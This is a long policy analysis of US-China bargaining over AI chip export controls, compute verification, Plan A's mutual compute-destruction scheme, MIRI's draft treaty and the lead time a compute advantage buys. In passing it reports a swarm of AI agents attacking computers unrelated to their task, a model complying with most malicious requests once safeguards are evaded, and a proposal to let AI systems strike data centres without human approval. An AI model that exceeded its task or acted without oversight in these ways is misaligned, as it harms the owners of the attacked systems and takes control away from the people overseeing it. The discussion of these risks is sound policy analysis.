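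Threats that hurt China without deciding the race come closest to this. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care most about spreading AI through the economy, which suggests threatening to cut off the chips that Chinese companies use to run finished models. Losing those chips would damage their businesses, though it would also slow their research somewhat. China would probably retaliate by restricting its mineral exports, which would increase the harm to the United States too. If p were 0.65, a were 0.3 and b were 0.35, the range would run from 0.35 to 1, leaving ample room for an equal split. But such a threat is also harder to believe, since carrying it out would hurt the United States as well as China.

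So far the example has assumed that both governments agree on the odds. Goldstein lists failures of information among the standard causes of war, and they could easily occur with AI because neither country can measure the other's capabilities well. Suppose Washington thinks p is 0.7 and its cost of racing is 0.1, so it demands at least 0.6. Beijing thinks p is only 0.4 and its cost of racing is 0.1, so it will concede at most 0.5. At least one of them must be wrong about the odds, but each would rather race than accept the other's best offer.

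A show of throttling could correct Beijing's estimate. If China came to believe that p was 0.55 and b was 0.15, it would accept an American share of up to 0.7, and a deal would become possible unless the same events made Washington raise its demand by more than 0.1. If Washington came to believe that it would lose 0.25 by racing, it would accept a share as low as 0.45, and the two could agree on an equal split even if Beijing's views stayed the same.

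### Selling chips only on conditions

Washington could offer chips as an incentive without first threatening anything. It could sell them to Chinese companies on condition that each chip report its location or run in a data centre that inspectors could visit. This requires less of China than trade throttling for pacing does, because Beijing would not have to limit its developers or sign a treaty. Sales could also begin with a few willing buyers.

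Conditional sales would achieve less than a throttling deal. Verification features on exported chips cannot be used to monitor Huawei's chips or chips in the United States, and knowing where a chip is does not slow AI development. The Chinese government could also discourage companies from buying the chips, as it did with the H20. A throttling deal would cover all of a country's frontier development, whatever chips it used, but it would require the Chinese government's agreement and much wider access for inspectors. Conditional sales are therefore more useful as preparation for a pacing agreement than as a substitute for one. They would give both countries practice with inspections and allow inspectors to monitor some Chinese compute.

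AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a different condition. The United States could try to keep its compute advantage at a fixed level, rather than as large as possible, by pegging the quality of the chips it sells to the performance of China's own. As Huawei's chips improved, Chinese companies could buy better American chips.

Pegging quality alone would not be enough, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips with more of them. The article notes that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s. The peg would also need a limit on volume. The existing H200 licences already contain a rough limit. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that they cap sales to China at half of Nvidia's sales in the United States. The United States currently has about seven times China's compute, and keeping that lead would require a much lower cap.

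Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a permanently fixed American advantage. A sale avoids this problem because the buyer doesn't have to endorse the seller's policy and can keep building its own chips. But for the same reason, the seller gets no promise about what China will do with the chips.

Another version would apply the same conditions to every country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that control the supply of chips would use that control to support the safeguards of an international AI agency. A rule that any buyer could meet would look less like a measure against China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exchange, offering civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons. China joined only in 1992, as one of the five countries the treaty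 recognises as nuclear powers, so it never had to accept the lower status the treaty gives to others.

Whatever the conditions, it would be risky for Washington to deliver a large stock of chips on the day China signed, because China could keep them and break the agreement. China would then be in a better position to race than before, which in the model means a lower p. Renting out the chips would avoid this.

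Delivering the chips in instalments also helps. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. A supply agreement would work in much the same way, with each side deciding every few months whether to continue. The rapid growth of compute favours the supplier. If deliveries grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with world sales, each year's delivery would contain one and a half times as much computing power as all the earlier ones combined, so a country that cheated would lose more computing power in the next year than it had received so far. The effect would weaken once Huawei could replace a large part of the supply.

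### Whether Beijing would believe the threat and the promise

For the threat to work, China has to believe that Washington would restrict its chip supply. For much of 2025 and 2026 it had good reason to doubt this, because Washington had reversed its H20 ban within months and smugglers were moving large quantities of restricted chips. The threat is more believable now. Nanos and colleagues argued in December 2026 that the United States had begun to escalate, and that investors and suppliers were holding back from anything related to China. There is still a risk that China will retaliate.

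A threat to withhold chips also fails if Beijing expects Washington to withhold them whatever China does, because concessions would then gain it nothing. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that strong controls on chips and chipmaking "should not be up for negotiation". Chinese officials who expect a later administration to share that view would doubt any promise to lift the controls.

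Beijing could instead expect to get the chips without making concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Trump allowed H200 sales only six weeks after agreeing the 2025 truce with Xi, and apparently received nothing from China in return. Beijing has no reason to make concessions for the chips if it expects either never to get them or to get them anyway.

Legislation could make the threat to withhold chips more believable, but it could also weaken the promise to sell them. If the AI Overwatch Act became law, the president could not easily end its ban on chip sales early in return for inspections, unless Congress wrote an exception for that purpose into the law. Beijing would then know what it had to do and what it would get. A later president would also find the exception harder to withdraw than a licence, although a later Congress could still repeal it.

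Even if both governments intended to keep their promises, China would need to know that the United States would recognise its compliance. Estimates of China's compute are so uncertain that American officials could always suspect a hidden stock of chips and refuse to deliver the next instalment. China could then suspect the Americans of using that uncertainty as an excuse.

This kind of distrust makes any agreement worth less to both sides. If it reduces the value of a deal by 0.1 for each side, the range with the larger American lead shrinks from 0.75–1 to 0.85–0.9. If the reduction is 0.125, almost any disagreement about terms will prevent a deal. For the same reason, Marsh favours early spending on verification, which would widen the range without strengthening either country's position in the race. He suggests beginning with a narrow agreement in which both countries disclose their progress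 in AI and let each other verify their large data centres.

Better verification would not solve the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the Chinese government is largely unwilling to make or honour strong international commitments on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. If this is right, offering chips is premature, but pressure without an offer gives China no reason to become more willing.

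Leicht and Singer think China's position reflects its rivalry with the United States and may not last. It could change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the bargaining model, b would then rise without any American threat, and the range would widen. Nobody knows whether this would happen soon enough. If American leverage peaks in 2027 and Chinese leaders become worried in 2030, Washington will have much less to offer by the time they are most willing to make a deal.

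### Would the demand look like containment?

Chinese suspicion of American AI safety proposals goes beyond the reaction to Amodei's essay. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that even safety talks could be an attempt to hold China back. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls mentioning in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

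If Washington backed a demand by cutting off chips, it would seem to confirm the suspicion. It might also speed up the building of a separate supply chain and weaken the Chinese officials who want to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may not be racing towards superintelligence now, but could feel compelled to start if it comes to believe that the United States is, so a threat intended to prevent a race could contribute to starting it.

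Supporters of a conditional threat can answer that the United States is already withholding chips without naming anything China could do to end the restrictions. Attaching a condition would give China a way out. A government that only wanted to contain China would have no reason to offer a way out, and even less reason to slow its own companies. If American developers slowed down at the same time as Chinese ones, and the agreement let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, Chinese officials could check whether the United States was keeping its side.

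This answer is convincing only if the terms really are mutual. If the United States demanded that both countries slow by half while it kept seven times as much compute as China, China could reasonably call the deal containment with added inspections. That charge would be much harder to make against a schedule that let China close part of the gap. But such a schedule would also be harder to get through Congress, and Washington would have less reason to offer it as the American lead grew.

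Other writers would leave the threat out. Thorbecke wants to keep talks on AI risk separate from the economic contest, and says existential risks cannot become bargaining chips. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, criticises both those who want full treaties now and those who think China will move only if desperate. He believes the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also bases cooperation on mutual self-interest instead of trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is already the rational choice for each state.

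If Martin and Kelly are right, both governments have misjudged their own interests, and evidence about the dangers of AI would do more than a threat to bring about an agreement. The modest AI agreements at the 2026 summits offer some support for keeping chips out of talks about those dangers. Washington could pursue disclosure and incident warnings without mentioning chips, and save the offer to relax chip controls for a request that requires China to give something up, such as letting inspectors count Huawei's output at SMIC.

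## Agreements meant to last after the chip advantage is gone

A government that signs an agreement to get chips can leave once its own factories make enough. An agreement reached while the United States controls most of the supply therefore has to give China some other reason to stay. It also has to keep the United States from leaving, because American officials may regret their concessions as Chinese industry grows.

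Two proposals are detailed enough to show how an agreement could outlast the chip advantage. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let compute keep growing in data centres that both countries inspect, and would let each country disable the other's new chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with a monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. It would halt frontier training and the research that leads towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

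### Plan A's joint accounting of chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and the project puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

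Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the United States and China would keep track of AI chips. Inspectors from both countries would watch the factories of TSMC, Intel and SMIC, which could sell AI chips only to licensed customers. The governments would then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where each side could audit the other. Because inspectors would be inside SMIC from the start, growth in Chinese production would add to the compute under inspection as long as Beijing let the inspectors stay.

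The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Kokotajlo says that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres belonging to big companies.

The estimate of 98.5 percent is well above the 78 percent of chips that Epoch AI has traced to an owner. But Epoch AI used public information, while Plan A assumes both governments open their records.

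Each government would also need to know where its own chips are. Kokotajlo worries about smuggling for this reason. If Beijing had lost track of smuggled chips, it could not prove that it wasn't hiding them, and a deal that both sides wanted might fail.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two countries could start without it by sending people to each other's data centres to check that the machines were off. Customers would lose the services that ran on those machines during a six-to-18-month crash programme to build transparent data centres. He estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would later add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

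Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own verification assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The estimate of one to two years therefore assumes a well-funded effort, and nobody has yet funded one on that scale.

### How long Plan A has to hold

In the scenario, frontier development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment. It then resumes under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Development stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and the countries use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

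According to Astral Codex Ten, the agreement probably won't last forever, and the two countries should get what they want from it within a decade or two, partly because arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, stopped working in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a dangerous model may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and inspectors could not find every cluster of that size.

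Friedman reports that the authors see about a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, with a 23 percent chance of failure within the first four years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, ranks a breakdown as a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects. Because failure is almost as likely as success, the consequences of a breakdown matter almost as much as the benefits of success.

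### Mutually assured compute destruction

If compute keeps growing under the agreement, a country that leaves in 2033 can race much faster than it could have in 2029. To counter this, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each country destroy the chips the other had installed since signing.

The proposal combines two methods. New chips would need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep working. Each country would also put its new data centres in third countries within the rival's reach, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. If the agreement broke down, each side could stop sending the codes and seize the other's sites, though staff there would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo wants both methods because officials may suspect that a coded switch could be hacked, while foreign sites are simple to understand but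 politically awkward. He hopes that destroying chips in Mongolia would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at Virginia.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, says that countries would keep some chips from before the agreement in storage, in proportion to the compute they had then. The United States had 80 percent, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. By 2040, their shares of working compute would be 35, 20 and 45 percent. The United States would therefore have 1.75 times as much compute as China with the agreement in force, but 10 times as much if both sides destroyed the new chips, leaving only the stored ones.

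These numbers show how Plan A could make a temporary chip advantage last. China could build a large chip industry under the agreement, but if it left, it would risk losing what that industry had produced and returning to its old position. That threat would work even if China no longer wanted American chips.

But the threat would restrain China more than the United States. If China cheated, Washington could restore a tenfold lead by destroying the new chips. Beijing could punish American cheating only by cutting its own compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. Forethought notes that this would probably hurt China's chances in the race that followed.

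A tenfold American lead would also be brief if China's chip factories survived, because they would soon make more chips than either country had in storage. Forethought therefore thinks the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. Plan A would put both in special zones that the other side could easily destroy. Forethought argues that those zones would contain most of the physical economy by the later years.

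### If the agreement breaks after compute has grown

Forethought compares an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, to a fire, and the accumulated chips to dry tinder that people pile up inside a city while trying to control it. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would then be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

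*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of questions for further research, gives a central estimate of six instead of five, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The table applies these numbers to an intelligence explosion that would have taken one year in 2030.

| Speed-up from ten times as much compute | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
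| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The durations for 2040 come from extrapolating an uncertain estimate across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so they are little more than illustrations. But even in the slowest case for 2033, the other country has only a month to notice what is happening, debate it and act.

Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Companies could research new methods, but governments would forbid the use of any they judged too risky, and anyone who cheated could apply all the forbidden methods at once. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week or two, each country might break the agreement for fear that another would break it first.

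How much this matters depends on what would have happened without an agreement. Someone who thinks a race will almost certainly end in extinction loses little if a later race is faster. Forethought contrasts this person with someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of compute to prevent any intelligence explosion. On the second person's view, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

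Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work quickly enough. A country that cheated could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, copy its models to other sites before losing its data centres, and send troops to defend them. Enforcement would become more complicated as other regions caught up. If the United States could destroy only some of Europe's data centres and China could destroy the others, the United States would depend on China to act.

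Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out its threat to punish cheating. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack, but under Plan A it would discourage the punishment, because the punishing government would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Companies would also lobby fiercely against the punishment.

One remedy Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but also make a false alarm much more dangerous. Friedman sees this danger even in the original plan. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, but these data centres could not, so each side might strike early for fear of losing the chance.

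Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that destruction should involve heavy losses, so that governments would threaten it only to stop something worse and would settle ordinary disputes through diplomacy. He expects violations to be discovered quickly because frontier data centres would publish their research activity as it happened, for rival companies and academics to read.

Kokotajlo also accepted that the threat might fail. A new American president might believe companies that said they could build superintelligence safely, and other countries might be worried but not worried enough to wreck their economies. He thinks the world would still be better off than it is now, because researchers would have had several extra years to study the problem.

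This reply works if governments judge the danger correctly. But Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe. A government that made the same mistake about a rival's system would not destroy the data centres in time.

### Who gains while the agreement is in force

Plan A would require frontier developers to publish their methods, so the United States would give up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo says the country would keep a lead in compute. He also thinks the United States would lose less by publishing than it seems, because Chinese intelligence services are probably getting the algorithms already.

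The American lead would still be much smaller than before. By Forethought's figures, China would go from a tenth as much compute as the United States to more than half as much. If the agreement then failed and nobody destroyed the chips, China could start a new race from near parity, and its industrial strength might help it win. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably leave the world under one dictator. Even so, it judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

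Friedman's main criticism is that Washington and Beijing could both fear AI and still disagree about how to divide power. Beijing would like access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspectors can find out whether a country has kept its promises, but the country still needs a reason to keep them as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

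Kokotajlo answers that the terms are open to negotiation. The United States could ask for a larger compute advantage in return for sharing its research. He expects constant bargaining, much like during the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials cooperated closely while their countries spied on each other. He also expects a breakdown of the agreement to hurt both countries more each year, as their economies come to depend on the new data centres.

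Flexible terms would help, but China's bargaining position would improve as its chip industry grew. Kokotajlo suggests that Beijing might sign because it had come to fear losing control of AI, or because it had realised it would not catch up with the United States. Successful Chinese chip production would remove the second reason. The agreement would then depend on China's fear of AI, its share of the economic gains and the threat to its new data centres.

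Friedman doubts that fear would be enough. Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry they controlled to a stronger one that foreigners inspected. The host countries would also have demands. Kokotajlo thinks that money, shares in the data centres and some influence over AI could persuade them, and that China could build elsewhere if Canada refused.

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and concessions that each side could withdraw. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view since publishing the scenario. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would then take the request more seriously.

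### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would stop frontier development until it was safe to continue. People could keep using existing AI systems, but new training runs would be limited to 10^24 operations, well below the largest runs companies already perform.

The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the limit on training, though it seems extremely low. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A group of 1,000 could do it in under a month.

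Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility, so governments would need to gather scattered chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, which explains a closely related draft, says this should be straightforward to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For smaller ones, each government would collect its own country's chips under the supervision of an international agency. Inspectors would also track new chips from TSMC's and China's factories to a declared site.

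The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, better algorithms would make the threshold of 16 chips less effective. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years 16 H100s could produce the equivalent of a 10^24-operation model in about seven months instead of five years. Governments would have to either keep lowering the threshold or stop the research.

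The draft acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American technological lead, forgo some benefits of AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and cost industry and investors a great deal. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be far more dangerous.

That belief would also be the main reason to keep the agreement once China could make its own chips. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its citizens has no use for extra chips to build it. But if a later Chinese or American government stopped believing this, it could expel the inspectors and start training with every chip its country had gathered. If chip factories had kept running during the halt, it would have many more chips than when the halt began, which is the weakness Gan found in long pauses.

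### Growing compute or restricting it

Plan A would slow progress in algorithms and let compute grow. Forethought leans towards the reverse, at least at first. Under this approach, governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and capabilities would rise slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, the countries would have to spend years building chips before they could race at full speed.

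This would also hold back China's chip industry. The American advantage would then last as long as the agreement did. That would reassure Washington but give Beijing less reason to sign, since Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place.

Kokotajlo calls Forethought's proposal reasonable but prefers to let compute grow, because governments can reverse that growth by destroying data centres but can't reverse the invention of an algorithm. More compute could also make it practical to build AI in safer but less efficient ways. If a safer method needed ten times as much compute, developers could have enough to use it after a year or two of growth. Today's models, for example, do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which later designs might abandon because it is inefficient. Kokotajlo also suspects that new designs cause more of the danger than larger versions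 of familiar ones.

Forethought agrees that growing compute is probably the safer way to increase capabilities, but it isn't sure which approach is better overall. Its argument for starting with software is that governments could easily allow more compute later, whereas a government that started with compute and changed its mind would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories. But a government that started with software could not take back dangerous algorithms, which weakens the argument.

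Restricting compute is easier to enforce, as the AI Futures Project concedes. Officials can count factories and lithography machines, but they may struggle to recognise a dangerous idea. In response to the project's announcement, one reader imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper about training data. The company's model becomes slightly more capable in ways that standard tests miss, and other companies copy the method before regulators finish discussing it. Months later, a safety measurement gets worse, and a busy American president has to decide whether this is worth a confrontation.

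The same reader would go further and have both sides destroy the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making them. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, so if the agreement broke down, there would be time to negotiate a new one. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world where everyone else had stopped. The reader replied that most of the hidden chips would fail after about five years, and that any attempt to build an army with them would be easy to notice.

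### When small clusters are enough

In Plan A, a secret project should progress slowly because it has so little compute. Its example is a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029 and use half of them for AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project would have.

At the AI Futures Project's central estimate of six, the secret project would need about 60 years to do what all the others together could do in one year. At the low end of the interval, it would need 18 years. If the project somehow obtained all 3 million chips that inspectors had missed (1.5 percent of the total), it would need about 15 years at the central estimate and seven at the low end. Copying other developers' published research would shorten all these times.

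Another reader of the announcement argued that restricting large data centres cannot prevent extinction while researchers remain free to publish, because someone might eventually find an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons.

The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions could have benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm and could then use it in secret.

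Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about small secret projects should worry even more about the present. He argued that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months with the compute they already have. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it does not make an agreement easier to enforce. If 16 chips were enough to cheat, a government could account for 98.5 percent of its compute and still cheat with the rest.

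## Using a compute lead to gain time for safety work

The United States could use its lead to slow down and do safety research, instead of bargaining with it for an agreement with China. An agreement would need Beijing's consent and might later break down, while the United States could slow down on its own. The time gained could not exceed the lead, so the strategy depends on how many months long the lead is and whether anyone would give up those months.

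### Plan B, or burning the lead

The AI Futures Project calls this strategy Plan B, or "burn the lead". Marsh describes it as the plan for a US government that takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement with China. The government would build a lead of at least a year and develop the most capable AI systems that people could still control. It would then use up the lead by having those systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI do what its developers intend. Willing companies would join the effort, and the government would sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, such as Chinese ones.

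Marsh thinks Plan B is much safer than leaving the race to companies, but roughly twice as likely as Plan A to end in a takeover by AI or by people who control it. One reason is that the United States would still have a rival after using up its lead. Washington could then deploy AI powerful enough to impose its will on China, or hand control to superhuman systems that might be misaligned. It could also negotiate, but years of hostile chip production would have made compliance harder to check. China might anticipate the threat and escalate, perhaps to war. Plan B would also concentrate power within the United States, because leaders could cite national security to keep the best models to themselves.

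Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treats Plan B as a last resort. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. American development would resume only if China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, and it would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing the race.

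### Anthropic's case for a lead and for pacing

In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk about a similar strategy. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He favoured export controls because they widen the lead by holding the rival back, whereas speeding up American companies would leave less time for care. He added that the attempt might be futile.

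In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028 to explain its aim of a 12 to 24 month American lead over China. In the first, the US government has tightened its controls and disrupted distillation, and China does not match the models American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

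Anthropic also gives evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to want American developers ahead, but they do not show that a longer lead would make American developers more careful. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so American developers have not yet given up any of it to gain time for safety work.

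By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and seeking coordination with China.

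The plan still depends on holding China back. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) highlights the plan's "China clause", his term for the condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, again rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also endorsed the three chip bills that Congress may add to the defence authorisation. On this view, American companies can slow down by an extra month for every month that chip controls add to their lead.

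### How many months a compute lead is worth

Suppose that both countries use the same algorithms and that a model's capability depends only on effective compute. The leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. After t years the follower has G^t times as much as it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when G^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lead time:

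t = ln R / ln G years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If, for illustration, the follower's hardware also triples each year, G is 6 × 3 = 18. The table uses this value with several compute ratios, most of them from Rhodium Group's scenarios.

| Compute ratio (R) | Where the ratio comes from | Lead time |
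|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030, transactional policy and successful Chinese production | 4.6 months |
| 6 | Before strict enforcement | 7.4 months |
| 12 | 2027, strict enforcement | 10.3 months |
| 17 | 2030, strict enforcement and slow Chinese production | 11.8 months |
| 18 | Needed for a 12-month lead | 12 months |
| 324 | Needed for a 24-month lead | 24 months |

Each doubling of the ratio, whether from 3 to 6 or from 6 to 12, adds just under three months. Strict enforcement would add only that much time in 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. That lead would provide ten months, so reaching even the low end of Anthropic's target would require some advantage besides chips.

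The leader can use up its lead all at once or gradually, but the total delay is the same. If it is 7.4 months ahead and stops, the follower catches up after 7.4 months. If it continues at half speed, the follower catches up after 14.8 months, but the leader makes 7.4 months of progress in that time, so the delay is still 7.4 months. A cautious government would give up only part of its lead. If it gave up a quarter, as in Amodei's example from 2025, it would gain less than two months at a ratio of 6 and about two and a half at a ratio of 12.

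Slowing down uses up the lead in models but not the lead in chips. A leader that let the follower catch up would still have R times as much compute and could regain its lead by using all of it. But that would require advancing very quickly, which the leader had slowed down to avoid.

### Secrets, theft and self-improving AI

The formula omits several things that could lengthen or shorten the lead. One is that American companies do not publish all their methods. If they could keep a full year of algorithmic progress secret, their algorithms would be six times as efficient as Chinese ones, which would lengthen the lead by 7.4 months, as much as having six times as many chips would. With a compute ratio of 12, the total lead would be almost 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range.

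Theft and distillation, by contrast, shorten the lead. A country that stole a finished model would have it immediately, however few chips it had for training. For ratios of 6 and 7, the formula gives a lead of seven to eight months, which fits Wang and Chhabra's estimates that the United States is six to nine months ahead. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the effects of secrecy and copying could roughly cancel out.

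Copied algorithms may also help the follower less than they helped the leader. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In an invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower with only enough chips for smaller runs would therefore be further behind than you would expect from its chip count.

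However, the compute ratio compares countries, while individual companies train the models. Suppose the largest American developer has a quarter of American compute and the largest Chinese developer has half of China's. A national ratio of 6 would then shrink to 3 between the two companies, which would give the American company a lead of 4.6 months. The American government could increase this lead by combining its companies' compute, as Plan B might require, but that would give one project even more power.

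Slowing the leader can also slow a follower that relies on copying. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that limits on American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Gan's economic model makes the same assumption. If the United States slowed down to use its lead for safety work, the lead could therefore last longer than the formula implies.

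The calculation is least reliable when AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the extent of this at one company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below 50 percent because extra compute also speeds up research, and a company has a reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

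If AI help raised algorithmic progress from a factor of 6 to a factor of 12 per year in both countries, G would be 36, and a compute ratio of 6 would give the leader a 6-month lead instead of 7.4 months. If the leader accelerated first, it would extend its capability lead. But the follower might gain the same help as soon as it reached the leader's present level, so the leader could not safely wait until the last month of its lead to act.

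### Kaplan's statement on algorithms

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

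That is a modest amount of computing for a country. About 32,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do it in three months. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 27 times that many H100s. In an online comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's statement "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring compute, since much smaller clusters than people had assumed could soon be dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, so the largest may have used more.

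Chip controls therefore cannot prevent a Chinese company from doing one training run of this size. They can still limit how many experiments it does beforehand, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This supports Anthropic's earlier claim that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms.

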